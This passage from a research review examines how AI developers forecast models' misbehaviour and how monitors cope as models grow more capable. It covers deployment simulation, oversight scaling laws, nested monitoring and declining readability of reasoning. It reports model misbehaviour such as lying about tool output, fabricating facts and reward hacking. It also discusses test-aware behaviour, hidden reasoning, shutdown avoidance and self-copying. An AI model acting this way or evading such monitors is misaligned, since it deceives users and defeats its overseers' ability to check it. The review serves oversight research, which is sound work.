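5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some involved forbidden content, such as help with violent crime. Others were more relevant to forecasting values, such as lying about a tool's output or claiming to have finished an unfinished task.

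For the three later models, this gave 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This high correlation mostly means that the method could tell common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour. The actual rates ranged from less than 1 to more than 300 per 100,000 replies, so individual forecasts could be wrong by a factor of two or more without lowering the correlation much.

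A developer may care more about whether misbehaviour will become more or less common. For nine kinds of forbidden content, Williams and colleagues could compare their simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the existing tests in 7 (54%). Three of the tests' six misses were ties, because their score for extremism was zero every time. Without the extremism cases, the simulation would have been right in 9 of 10 cases and the tests in 7. When smaller changes were also counted, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the tests in 16.

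GPT-5.4 was the strictest trial. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
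| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, and a forecast that GPT-5.2's rate would continue would have been much closer. Calculator hacking is also the method's best example of finding a new behavior. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and searching simulated replies would have revealed it before that model's release.

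Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same (p = 0.66). The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the observed counts, so common misbehaviour had the most influence. The result depended heavily on a few categories. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have scored better than the old rates, and without lying about tools it would have scored much worse. The simulation beat the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer would therefore do best to use the simulation for behaviour that is about to change and the old rate for everything else, but can't know beforehand which behaviour will change.

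Forecasting with the old rates requires no access to the new model and no problem-solving ability, so its good performance gives some support to the view that dispositions change slowly. However, the rates were hardly stable, since more than half changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in a single release.

### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.4 itself. For the actual forecast, it had continued conversations begun with GPT-5.2. Since the new test used the same users and questions as the real conversations, the difference between its misbehaviour rate and the real rate shows how much error came from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers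 suspect the main problem was a difference between their software and ChatGPT's own, which they have since fixed. A more capable monitor using the same faulty software would have made much the same errors.

The choice of conversations also affects accuracy. When the researchers used 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 (a collection called WildChat), the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts based on these conversations still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. An outside monitor with no access to OpenAI's records could therefore make a rough forecast.

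Agents that use software tools are harder to simulate, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the monitor is trying to foresee. For coding tasks, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 make up the tools' responses while the newer GPT-5.5 did the work. Another copy of GPT-5.4 then tried to tell the simulated runs from real ones. It initially mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the same simulator could consult the original conversation, the code, past tool responses and a read-only network connection. But fooling GPT-5.4 doesn't prove that the simulation would fool GPT-5.5 or a still more capable model.

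### An older model as the judge

GPT-5 Thinking, the oldest of the four models, graded all the replies, including those of GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that a weaker judge can help make useful forecasts about a somewhat more capable model, as long as it can see what that model does.

However, the check after release used the same graders, so it couldn't reveal misbehaviour that GPT-5 can't detect. Suppose GPT-5.4 misleads users in 100 of every 100,000 replies, both in simulation and in use, and GPT-5 detects half of these. The forecast and the measured outcome will both be 50. If GPT-5.4 also misleads users in another 300 replies in ways that GPT-5 can't detect, both figures will stay at 50 and the forecast will still look perfect. The correlation of 0.91 shows that GPT-5's grades for simulated replies matched its grades for real ones, but not that those grades were right. OpenAI had validated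 the graders separately.

The monitored model also made GPT-5's job easier, because GPT-5 could read the model's written reasoning as well as its reply when judging misaligned behaviour. For example, a reply counts as fabricating facts if it presents something as true that the model's reasoning indicates is false, so GPT-5 can spot this without knowing the truth. Williams and colleagues warn that this help could disappear if future models reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. In the test with public conversations, removing the reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

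### Learning to forecast from one run

Running a model many times before each decision takes a lot of computation. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained networks to forecast the results of many runs from a single one. The networks forecast how likely a model was to repeat its answer if asked again, and how much less likely that answer would become if someone deleted a particular part of the question.

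To obtain the right answers for training, they ran the monitored model ten times on each question and ten times on each shortened version. They then took a copy of the model, added a layer that outputs a number, and trained the whole copy to predict these results from one run's question, reasoning and answer. They call the trained copy a Behavior Forecaster. They compared it with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs but had no training on the outcomes. The scores are rank correlations:

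| Monitored model and forecast | Behavior Forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, repeated answers | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, deleted text | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, repeated answers | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, deleted text | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |

Overall, the Behavior Forecaster, a small model with the right training, beat two far more capable models that lacked that training. It used less than 1/10,000 of their estimated computing power. However, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly better at forecasting whether OLMo would repeat its answer on factual claims about Wikipedia articles.

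Levy and colleagues also asked OLMo itself, without extra training, to forecast from its own runs. It had the same weights and ability as the monitored model, but its best scores were only 0.226 for deleted text and 0.159 for repeated answers, well below those of the frontier models. These results do not show that a monitor needs to be as capable as the monitored model.

More plausibly, a monitor benefits from access to the monitored model's weights. Levy and colleagues conclude that starting from these weights was necessary for strong performance. When they started from a network of the same design with random weights, the score fell from 0.723 to 0.534 for deleted text and from 0.568 to 0.477 for repeated answers. But this was a weak comparison, because the random network had to learn to read English from a few thousand questions. Starting from another pretrained model might have worked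 as well as starting from OLMo's own weights, but the researchers didn't try it. Even the random network forecast repeated answers better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did, which suggests that training on past outcomes mattered most.

If the model's own weights do turn out to matter, a developer can give the monitor a copy. This would give the monitor an information advantage regardless of the size of the capability gap.

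Such a forecaster may work only on the kinds of question it has seen. When Levy and colleagues trained it on two datasets and tested it on a third, its score for repeated answers fell as low as 0.005, and it needed further training on the new dataset to recover. The questions were about mathematics, facts and logic. Levy and colleagues suggest that the method could forecast any behaviour that a program can label, which would include harmful choices on multiple-choice tests, but they haven't shown this.

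### Asking the model about itself

An approach that takes fewer resources would be to ask the monitored model how it will behave. This is most useful if the model has privileged access, meaning it can learn something about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence can't.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about its own replies to various prompts, such as what the second character would be or whether it would choose the option that brings more wealth. They then trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. In the reverse test, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o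 with 36.6%. A difference in general ability can't explain both results, because the model predicting itself was more accurate in each test.

Binder and colleagues suggested that the models might be simulating themselves, by internally working out the reply and then reading off the property they were asked to predict. This would explain why the models failed when the reply was long, for example when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write. The models' advantage in predicting themselves also disappeared for a behaviour closer to values. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would give in to pressure from a user, and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama. The researchers conceded that anyone who wants to know what a model would do can run it.

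Later work has cast doubt on the explanation. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that a model may predict itself better than another model does because the two differ in other ways, such as their training data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a related objection, that models predict similar models better and every model is most similar to itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter standard, under which a self-report must be more reliable than any outside method that requires no more computation. In its experiments, a simple classifier given only a numerical summary of the input did as well as the model. On the other side, *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites research in which models trained to explain their own computations explained them better than outside models did.

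For forecasts of values, the most relevant test is by Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*. They studied twelve models on nine tests, including tests of sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse. Each test measures how often a model misbehaves under many different conditions, and a good forecast predicts which conditions are worse. These are the average correlations with the measured rates:

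| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own past results | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given the same past results | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given those questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |
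| Running the model on newly invented scenarios | 0.14 |

The models seem to have had a rough theory of how AI systems behave but little special knowledge of themselves. Asking them about "you" mainly made their answers more flattering. They predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Newer and larger models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. Claude Sonnet 4 made better forecasts from the models' records than the models did, even though the twelve models included the newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

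A monitor can forecast a new model's behaviour surprisingly well from the average behaviour of other models, without running the new model, because models share many weaknesses. For reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, the forecast's correlation with actual behaviour was 0.89. But it was −0.09 on one test of whether agents follow policies, where models differed a lot. A monitor that relied on other models would therefore miss whatever was unusual about the new one.

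The poor result for invented scenarios shows that running the model isn't enough if the inputs are unrealistic. Agentic misalignment was an exception, with a correlation of 0.56. Williams and colleagues did better with real conversations, but the two studies measured success differently, so their correlations aren't directly comparable.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) gives an example where running a model works better than asking it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school mathematics problem whose answer was 623. When the researchers inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini in all ten, though both models predicted that the statement wouldn't change their answer. Training improved such predictions in three families of models, but the researchers didn't find consistent signs that the improvement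 came from privileged access.

Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own record to predict itself also changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict, so its predictions partly described how it behaved before the training. Levy and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate copy and leaving the monitored model unchanged.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to estimate such risks from smaller samples. A model that replies safely to a test query once might not do so on another try, so they estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it will show the bad behaviour.

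Most of the risk comes from the few worst queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, Jones and colleagues found that it approximately follows

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. They estimated the constants by fitting a straight line to suitably transformed values of the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

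Suppose, for example, that $Q(100)$ is $10^{-8}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ is $10^{-4}$. Making the sample ten times larger has halved the exponent. If this continues, $Q(10{,}000)$ will be $10^{-2}$ and $Q(100{,}000)$ will be $10^{-1}$. The developer should expect a release with 100,000 queries to include about one that causes the behaviour at least one time in ten. An ordinary test with one reply to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing.

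When Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also tested misaligned choices by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts, each assigning it a job and personality, and asking whether it would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no tested prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative, which is when a forecast was most needed.

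The calculation requires almost no problem-solving ability, so a less capable monitor can do this part of the forecast. But someone still has to recognise the behaviour, and the future queries must come from the same source as the test queries. If a model would do something disastrous only when it had a real opportunity to escape its developer's control, a sample without such opportunities might not reveal this. The largest deployments in the study were also at most a thousand times the size of the test sets, whereas popular models answer billions of queries.

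### A fixed model in familiar situations

All these methods treat the monitored model as fixed. Let $m(w,D)$ be how often a model with weights $w$ misbehaves in situations drawn from a distribution $D$. Running the model today can estimate $m(w_t,D_t)$, where $w_t$ is its current weights and $D_t$ is the distribution of recent situations. Forecasting its values after it has learned for a further time $h$ would require estimating $m(w_{t+h},D_{t+h})$, and both the weights and the situations may have changed by then. For example, the two groups of models in *Behavioral Couplings* gave almost the same test results until identical further training changed them in different ways.

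Even without new training, a model can change as its context accumulates. Deployment simulation produces only one new reply per conversation, and the earlier replies come from the old model, so it doesn't show how the new model responds to its own earlier choices. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but that result may not hold for an agent that stores its own conclusions for months. Simulating those months would again mean guessing what the agent will encounter, and a wrong guess early on could affect everything that follows.

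The forecasts also assume that the model behaves the same way in simulation and in use. This is much more plausible for simulations of real conversations than for standard tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of runs from every group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. A more capable model might still notice subtler clues, such as earlier replies that it wouldn't have written itself. If it behaved well whenever it noticed them, the forecast would understate its misbehaviour. The check after release could reveal the mistake if the graders recognised the misbehaviour, but people would already be using the model.

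## How the gap changes as models outpace their monitors

The monitors in most of these experiments were either stronger than the monitored model or only a little weaker. GPT-5, for example, graded replies from GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released seven months later. A monitor that works now may not work on later models unless its owner keeps improving it.

### Frozen and trailing monitors

A frozen monitor stays the same while the models it watches improve, so the capability gap grows without limit. A trailing monitor stays a fixed time behind the most capable models, because its owner regularly replaces it with a newer one.

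The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into one scale, gives a rough idea of the difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, which compiles the index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If we round that to 15, a monitor four months behind the best models stays about 5 points behind them, while a frozen monitor that starts level with them is 15 points behind after one year and 45 after three. GPT-5 had the highest score when it came out in August 2025, and ten months later Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, which is 12.5 points higher.

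In practice, the gap would vary for an outside group that had to build its monitor from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The average gap in scores was 8 points instead of the expected 5, probably because scores rise in jumps. The lag had also widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI reports elsewhere that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023.

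A 5-point gap is also hard to measure, because the 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 alone spans 6.5 points, from 159.3 to 165.8.

The index doesn't measure forecasting skill. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.0, yet Claude Opus 4.6 ranked the cases better in Chen and colleagues' test. So a monitor that falls 15 points behind on the index may lose much of its forecasting accuracy or hardly any.

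Developers also have to be willing to keep a monitor up to date. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The paper argues that automating the research could widen or narrow this gap. It also notes that a company able to oversee its research adequately may still not do so because of the cost or delay.

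### Oversight as a contest

The most direct attempt to measure how oversight depends on the capability gap is by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent that is working against it. They rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer should win with probability

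$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. An overseer rated 400 points lower should win one game in eleven, or 9%.

Each model received two ratings per game, one for each role. Engels and colleagues compared these with the model's general rating $g$ on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. They proposed that skill in a role follows a line with a plateau at each end:

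$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & \text{if } g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha(g-g_1) & \text{if } g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & \text{if } g\ge g_2.\end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$, the model can't really play. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each extra point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points of skill, and above $g_2$, more general ability adds no further skill.

One test of this used a counting game in which two players take turns to count upwards by one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 16 can always win, because the opponent has to stop somewhere from 17 to 20. By the same reasoning, a player who says 1, 6 or 11 can also always win. Once a player knows this, greater intelligence can't improve its play. Programs that various language models wrote for the game roughly followed the predicted pattern, with some exceptions among the weaker models.

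The upper plateau is encouraging for simple monitoring tasks, such as counting harmful answers on a multiple-choice test, because monitors do them no worse as the models they test become more capable.

Between the plateaus, the result depends on how much each side gains from extra ability. Suppose an overseer and its opponent start with equal ratings in a game, and the general ability of the best models then rises by 400 points. These are the overseer's chances of winning, with invented values of $\alpha$:

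| Skill gained per point of general ability | Frozen overseer | Trailing overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer 0.5, opponent 1 | 9% | 24% |
| Overseer 1, opponent 0.5 | 24% | 76% |

An overseer's success can change even if it trails its opponent by a constant capability gap. The overseer becomes less successful if its opponent gains more from each improvement, and more successful if it gains more than its opponent.

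Engels and colleagues found that greater capability helped overseers more in some tasks and their opponents more in others. In Debate, where a judge decides which of two debaters is right, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Overseers also gained more than their opponents in Mafia, a party game about identifying a player with a secret role, and in Wargames, a simulation of an AI company. In Backdoor Code, where the overseer reviews a program for hidden flaws, the opponents gained much more, mostly because stronger models more often wrote programs that worked. Their working programs were no more likely to get past the overseer.

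### Chains of overseers

Replacing a monitor creates a new problem, because somebody has to check that the replacement is trustworthy. In what Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. If step $j$ succeeds with probability $p_j$, the whole chain of $n$ steps succeeds with probability

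$$P=\prod_{j=1}^{n}p_j.$$

Using more, shorter steps makes each check easier but adds chances to fail. Suppose the first overseer is 500 points below the final model in general ability but only 300 points below it in the game, and both sides gain one point of skill per point of general ability. A single check succeeds 15% of the time. With two steps, each check succeeds 43% of the time, and both succeed 18% of the time. With three steps, each check succeeds 55% of the time, but all three succeed only 16% of the time.

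The chain of monitors helps here because an overseer has a 200-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. Engels and colleagues proved that without such an advantage, a single step is best when both sides gain one point of skill per point of general ability. Intermediate monitors therefore don't help much unless the task already favours the monitor.

They then estimated how often the best chain would succeed when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer:

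| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than it is, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. All four estimates assume that skill keeps rising along the fitted lines and that the steps are independent, but a model that slipped through one check might sabotage the next. Success falls further as the gap grows beyond 400 points.

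### From contests to forecasts

Applying these laws to forecasts of values is conjecture, because the opponent in each game is trying to defeat the overseer and may get better at it as it becomes more capable. Many forecasts, such as predicting the effects of a fine-tuning dataset, involve no such opponent, however capable the model being trained. The laws seem most relevant to a model that recognises tests and adjusts its answers to mislead the monitor, because that model is working against the monitor. But Engels and colleagues told their models which side to play, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might behave differently.

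No one seems to have tested the conjecture directly since. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) draws on the framework to study deception in negotiations between models of unequal capability, and cites experiments in which the stronger model's deception increased with the capability gap. But negotiations are contests, as these games are. The nearest evidence from outside such contests may be Xu's test of nine monitors, whose scores barely rose with capability. If forecasting is similar, upgrading a monitor would improve its forecasts only slightly, although a frozen monitor's forecasts could still get worse if the monitored models become harder to forecast.

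Current practice can't settle the question either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using protocols for overseeing stronger models in production, and it found no literature on how human oversight could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that AI produces.

### How far ahead small models can forecast large ones

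A monitor could also study how a property changes as models get larger, then extrapolate to a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers have tried this mostly for capabilities. Language models' average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers train them with more computing power, but their performance on a particular skill may stay at chance level and then improve suddenly.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast when a skill would appear, using only models that didn't have it yet. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the skill appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more fine-tuning data shifts this point further. Let $E(D)$ be the level of text-prediction error at which the skill appears after fine-tuning on $D$ examples. They fitted

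$$E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

to models with 3 billion parameters, or weights, then extrapolated back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters provided the check.

The method predicted when a skill would appear, but not very far ahead. It could forecast skills that emerged at 4.3 times the computing power of the models it used on a test of general knowledge, 3.9 times on school mathematics, 2.3 times on grammar and 1.9 times on common sense. Snell and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's forecasts across a factor of 1,000, which concerned skills that smaller models already showed. If values behave similarly, a monitor could extrapolate a tendency visible in small models much further than one that first appears in large models.

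*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a regular relationship between a model's size and how often it ranks the correct next token among its top predictions. The relationship held across five orders of magnitude. The paper uses it to help explain why skills appear suddenly, but the law describes capabilities rather than values.

The nearest thing to such a law for values comes from Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*. Takemoto gave 75 model configurations thousands of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. The groups differed in nine ways, such as age, number, and whether they were crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much it changed the model's choices, then measured the distance $D$ between these nine numbers and those from a survey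 of human choices. For a model with $S$ parameters,

$$D\propto S^{-0.10}.$$

A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to the human average. Model size accounts for half of the variation in distance between models ($R^2=0.50$), so it would give quite rough forecasts. In Takemoto's fullest analysis, which also allowed for model family, release date and reasoning, a typical model's distance still differed from the prediction by a factor of about 1.23, nearly as large as the effect of making a model ten times bigger. The fit included models of every size, so it doesn't test whether a fit to small models alone would have predicted the results for large ones.

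The distance is also a very coarse measure. A model that favors saving the young too strongly can be as far from the human average as one that favors it too weakly. Most of the survey's participants came from Western countries, and their answers about car accidents are little help in predicting whether a model will lie or seek power. Reasoning brought small models noticeably closer to human choices but had less effect on large ones, so a law fitted with reasoning off might not hold with it on.

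Some evidence suggests that larger models would be easier to forecast. Takemoto's larger models lay closer to the trend line, and *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research in which larger models had more coherent preferences and were more opposed to having their values changed. But GPT-5.4 was less consistent than its smaller version in Ajayi and colleagues' test. No published law seems to predict how much a larger model's values will drift, or at what size a new disposition will appear. Weak-model transfer improved Chen and colleagues' forecasts, which suggests that smaller models' reactions to the same data are informative, at least over a modest range.

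### Reasoning that becomes harder to read

Many monitors rely on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This reasoning may become less informative as developers train models on harder problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the trainer rewards a model for a correct final answer, whatever reasoning came before it. The model could gradually start using words in ways that help it find the answer but that nobody else understands.

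Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study this change, which they call language drift. Let $P(z,y\mid x)$ be the probability that a person would write reasoning $z$ and answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $\pi(z,y\mid x)$ be the model's probability of doing so. The drift is

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{z,y}P(z,y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\right],$$

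where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over questions. It is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and it grows without limit as the model stops writing things that people would write.

They prove three theorems about it:

1. RLVR sets no upper limit on drift, because the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning.
2. Training on worked examples does set one, because the model has to keep giving those examples some probability.
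3. Any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

The theorems are less alarming than they sound. Under the first, drift can be unlimited but need not be, and the limit in the second could be enormous. The third holds even for a model whose reasoning stays perfectly readable. Suppose people answer a question correctly 80% of the time. A model that reasons exactly as they do, but gives the wrong answer only 1% of the time, has a drift of 0.43. If it gives the wrong answer 0.01% of the time, its drift is 1.34. Drift keeps rising as the mistakes disappear because the model's answers become less like people's.

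Sullivan and Koller accept that drift can come from the answers alone. But they argue that if human-looking reasoning were followed by the right answer on a problem people can't solve, the words would have changed their meaning. This argument seems less convincing for problems that a few people solve using ordinary language.

Their experiment is more direct evidence about readability. They trained three small models on school mathematics, five times with RLVR and five times on worked examples, changing the random seed each time. Then they cut each piece of reasoning short at various points and asked three other models to guess the answer it was leading to, without seeing the question. They also repeated the test with the other four runs of the same model as readers. The scores below compare RLVR with training on worked examples, and a negative score means that the reasoning was harder to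 follow after RLVR:

| Model | Accuracy after RLVR | Read by other models | Read by its sister runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Sullivan and Koller still found language drift in Llama and Gemma when they compared versions with similar accuracy. Qwen seems to be an exception because it could already solve many of the problems. Before training, it often gave the right answer and then kept writing new questions, so RLVR mainly had to teach it to stop, whereas Llama and Gemma had to learn something new. If this explanation is right, drift will be worst on the difficult new tasks that developers use to improve their most capable models.

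The sister runs started from the same model and learned from the same questions, so they were about equally capable, yet they had more trouble following each other's reasoning than the runs trained on worked examples did. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each sister run drifted in its own direction. Part of the difference may simply be that the runs trained on worked examples had all learned to imitate the same solutions. Still, equal capability evidently doesn't guarantee that a monitor will understand the monitored model's reasoning. The models were tiny, and the study used only one dataset, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown.

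Frontier models show signs of a related problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. The model card reported lower monitorability at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Gizmodo noted that several OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called readable reasoning valuable but "fragile".

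This differs from language drift, because a model can write clear English and still leave out what matters. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding reasoning in apparently unrelated text. Its findings came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and it judged Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop is encouraging, but if the monitors relied partly on the model's reasoning, some of it could reflect misbehaviour they could no longer detect.

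Future designs may make written reasoning even less useful. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its computation without writing it down. The experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that no one could follow a model's reasoning at all.

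As Xu's bound implies, even a more capable monitor can't recover relevant information that the model's written reasoning no longer contains. It might still find information that is there in an unfamiliar form. The monitor could also use other evidence. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning, and the model's internal activity is an obvious candidate. But Barez and colleagues warn of an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, which may widen as models grow.

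Reading the training data may also help less than it did with fine-tuning. In RLVR, the dataset contains only questions and correct answers. The model writes its own reasoning during training, so a monitor can't inspect it before the run starts.

### Accurate forecasts that come too late

A monitor can stay just as accurate and still become less useful because its warnings leave less time to act. Delays in testing reduce that time. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates how late evaluators would notice that models had crossed a capability threshold if they lacked the resources for a full set of tests.

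The threshold was completing half of the tasks that take a person about two weeks. Bova assumed that the length of task models can manage doubles every seven months, and that testing a model on a task twice as long costs about twice as much, so the longest tasks use most of the budget. If evaluators lose half their budget and drop the hardest tasks first, the longest task they can still afford is about half as long as before. Models would cover that difference in seven months on the assumed trend.

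Bova compared two ways of judging the results. The usual method adds up a model's success rates, giving harder tasks more weight. With a reduced budget, it detected the crossing late or, often, not at all. The other method fits a curve to how success falls as tasks get longer, then estimates the length at which the model would succeed half the time. It had no such lag, even with large budget cuts, although the evaluators were no more capable. However, the simulation favours this method because the simulated models' success rates followed a curve of the same kind. Nobody has shown that a model's values follow such a curve.

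The assumed rate of progress is also out of date. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that the length of tasks the best models can manage has doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, the best models can manage tasks about 60% longer at the end of a two-month evaluation than at the start, compared with 22% longer if the doubling time is seven months.

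The same problem affects forecasts of values. Suppose a monitor can reliably forecast the values of models up to 5 index points beyond those it has studied. If models improve by 15 points a year, the developer gets four months' notice. If testing takes six weeks and changing the training takes another two months, that is just enough time. If progress speeds up to 30 points a year, the notice falls to two months. The forecast is as accurate as before, but the developer finishes the changes six weeks too late. A more capable monitor would help only if it could forecast further ahead or finish its tests sooner.
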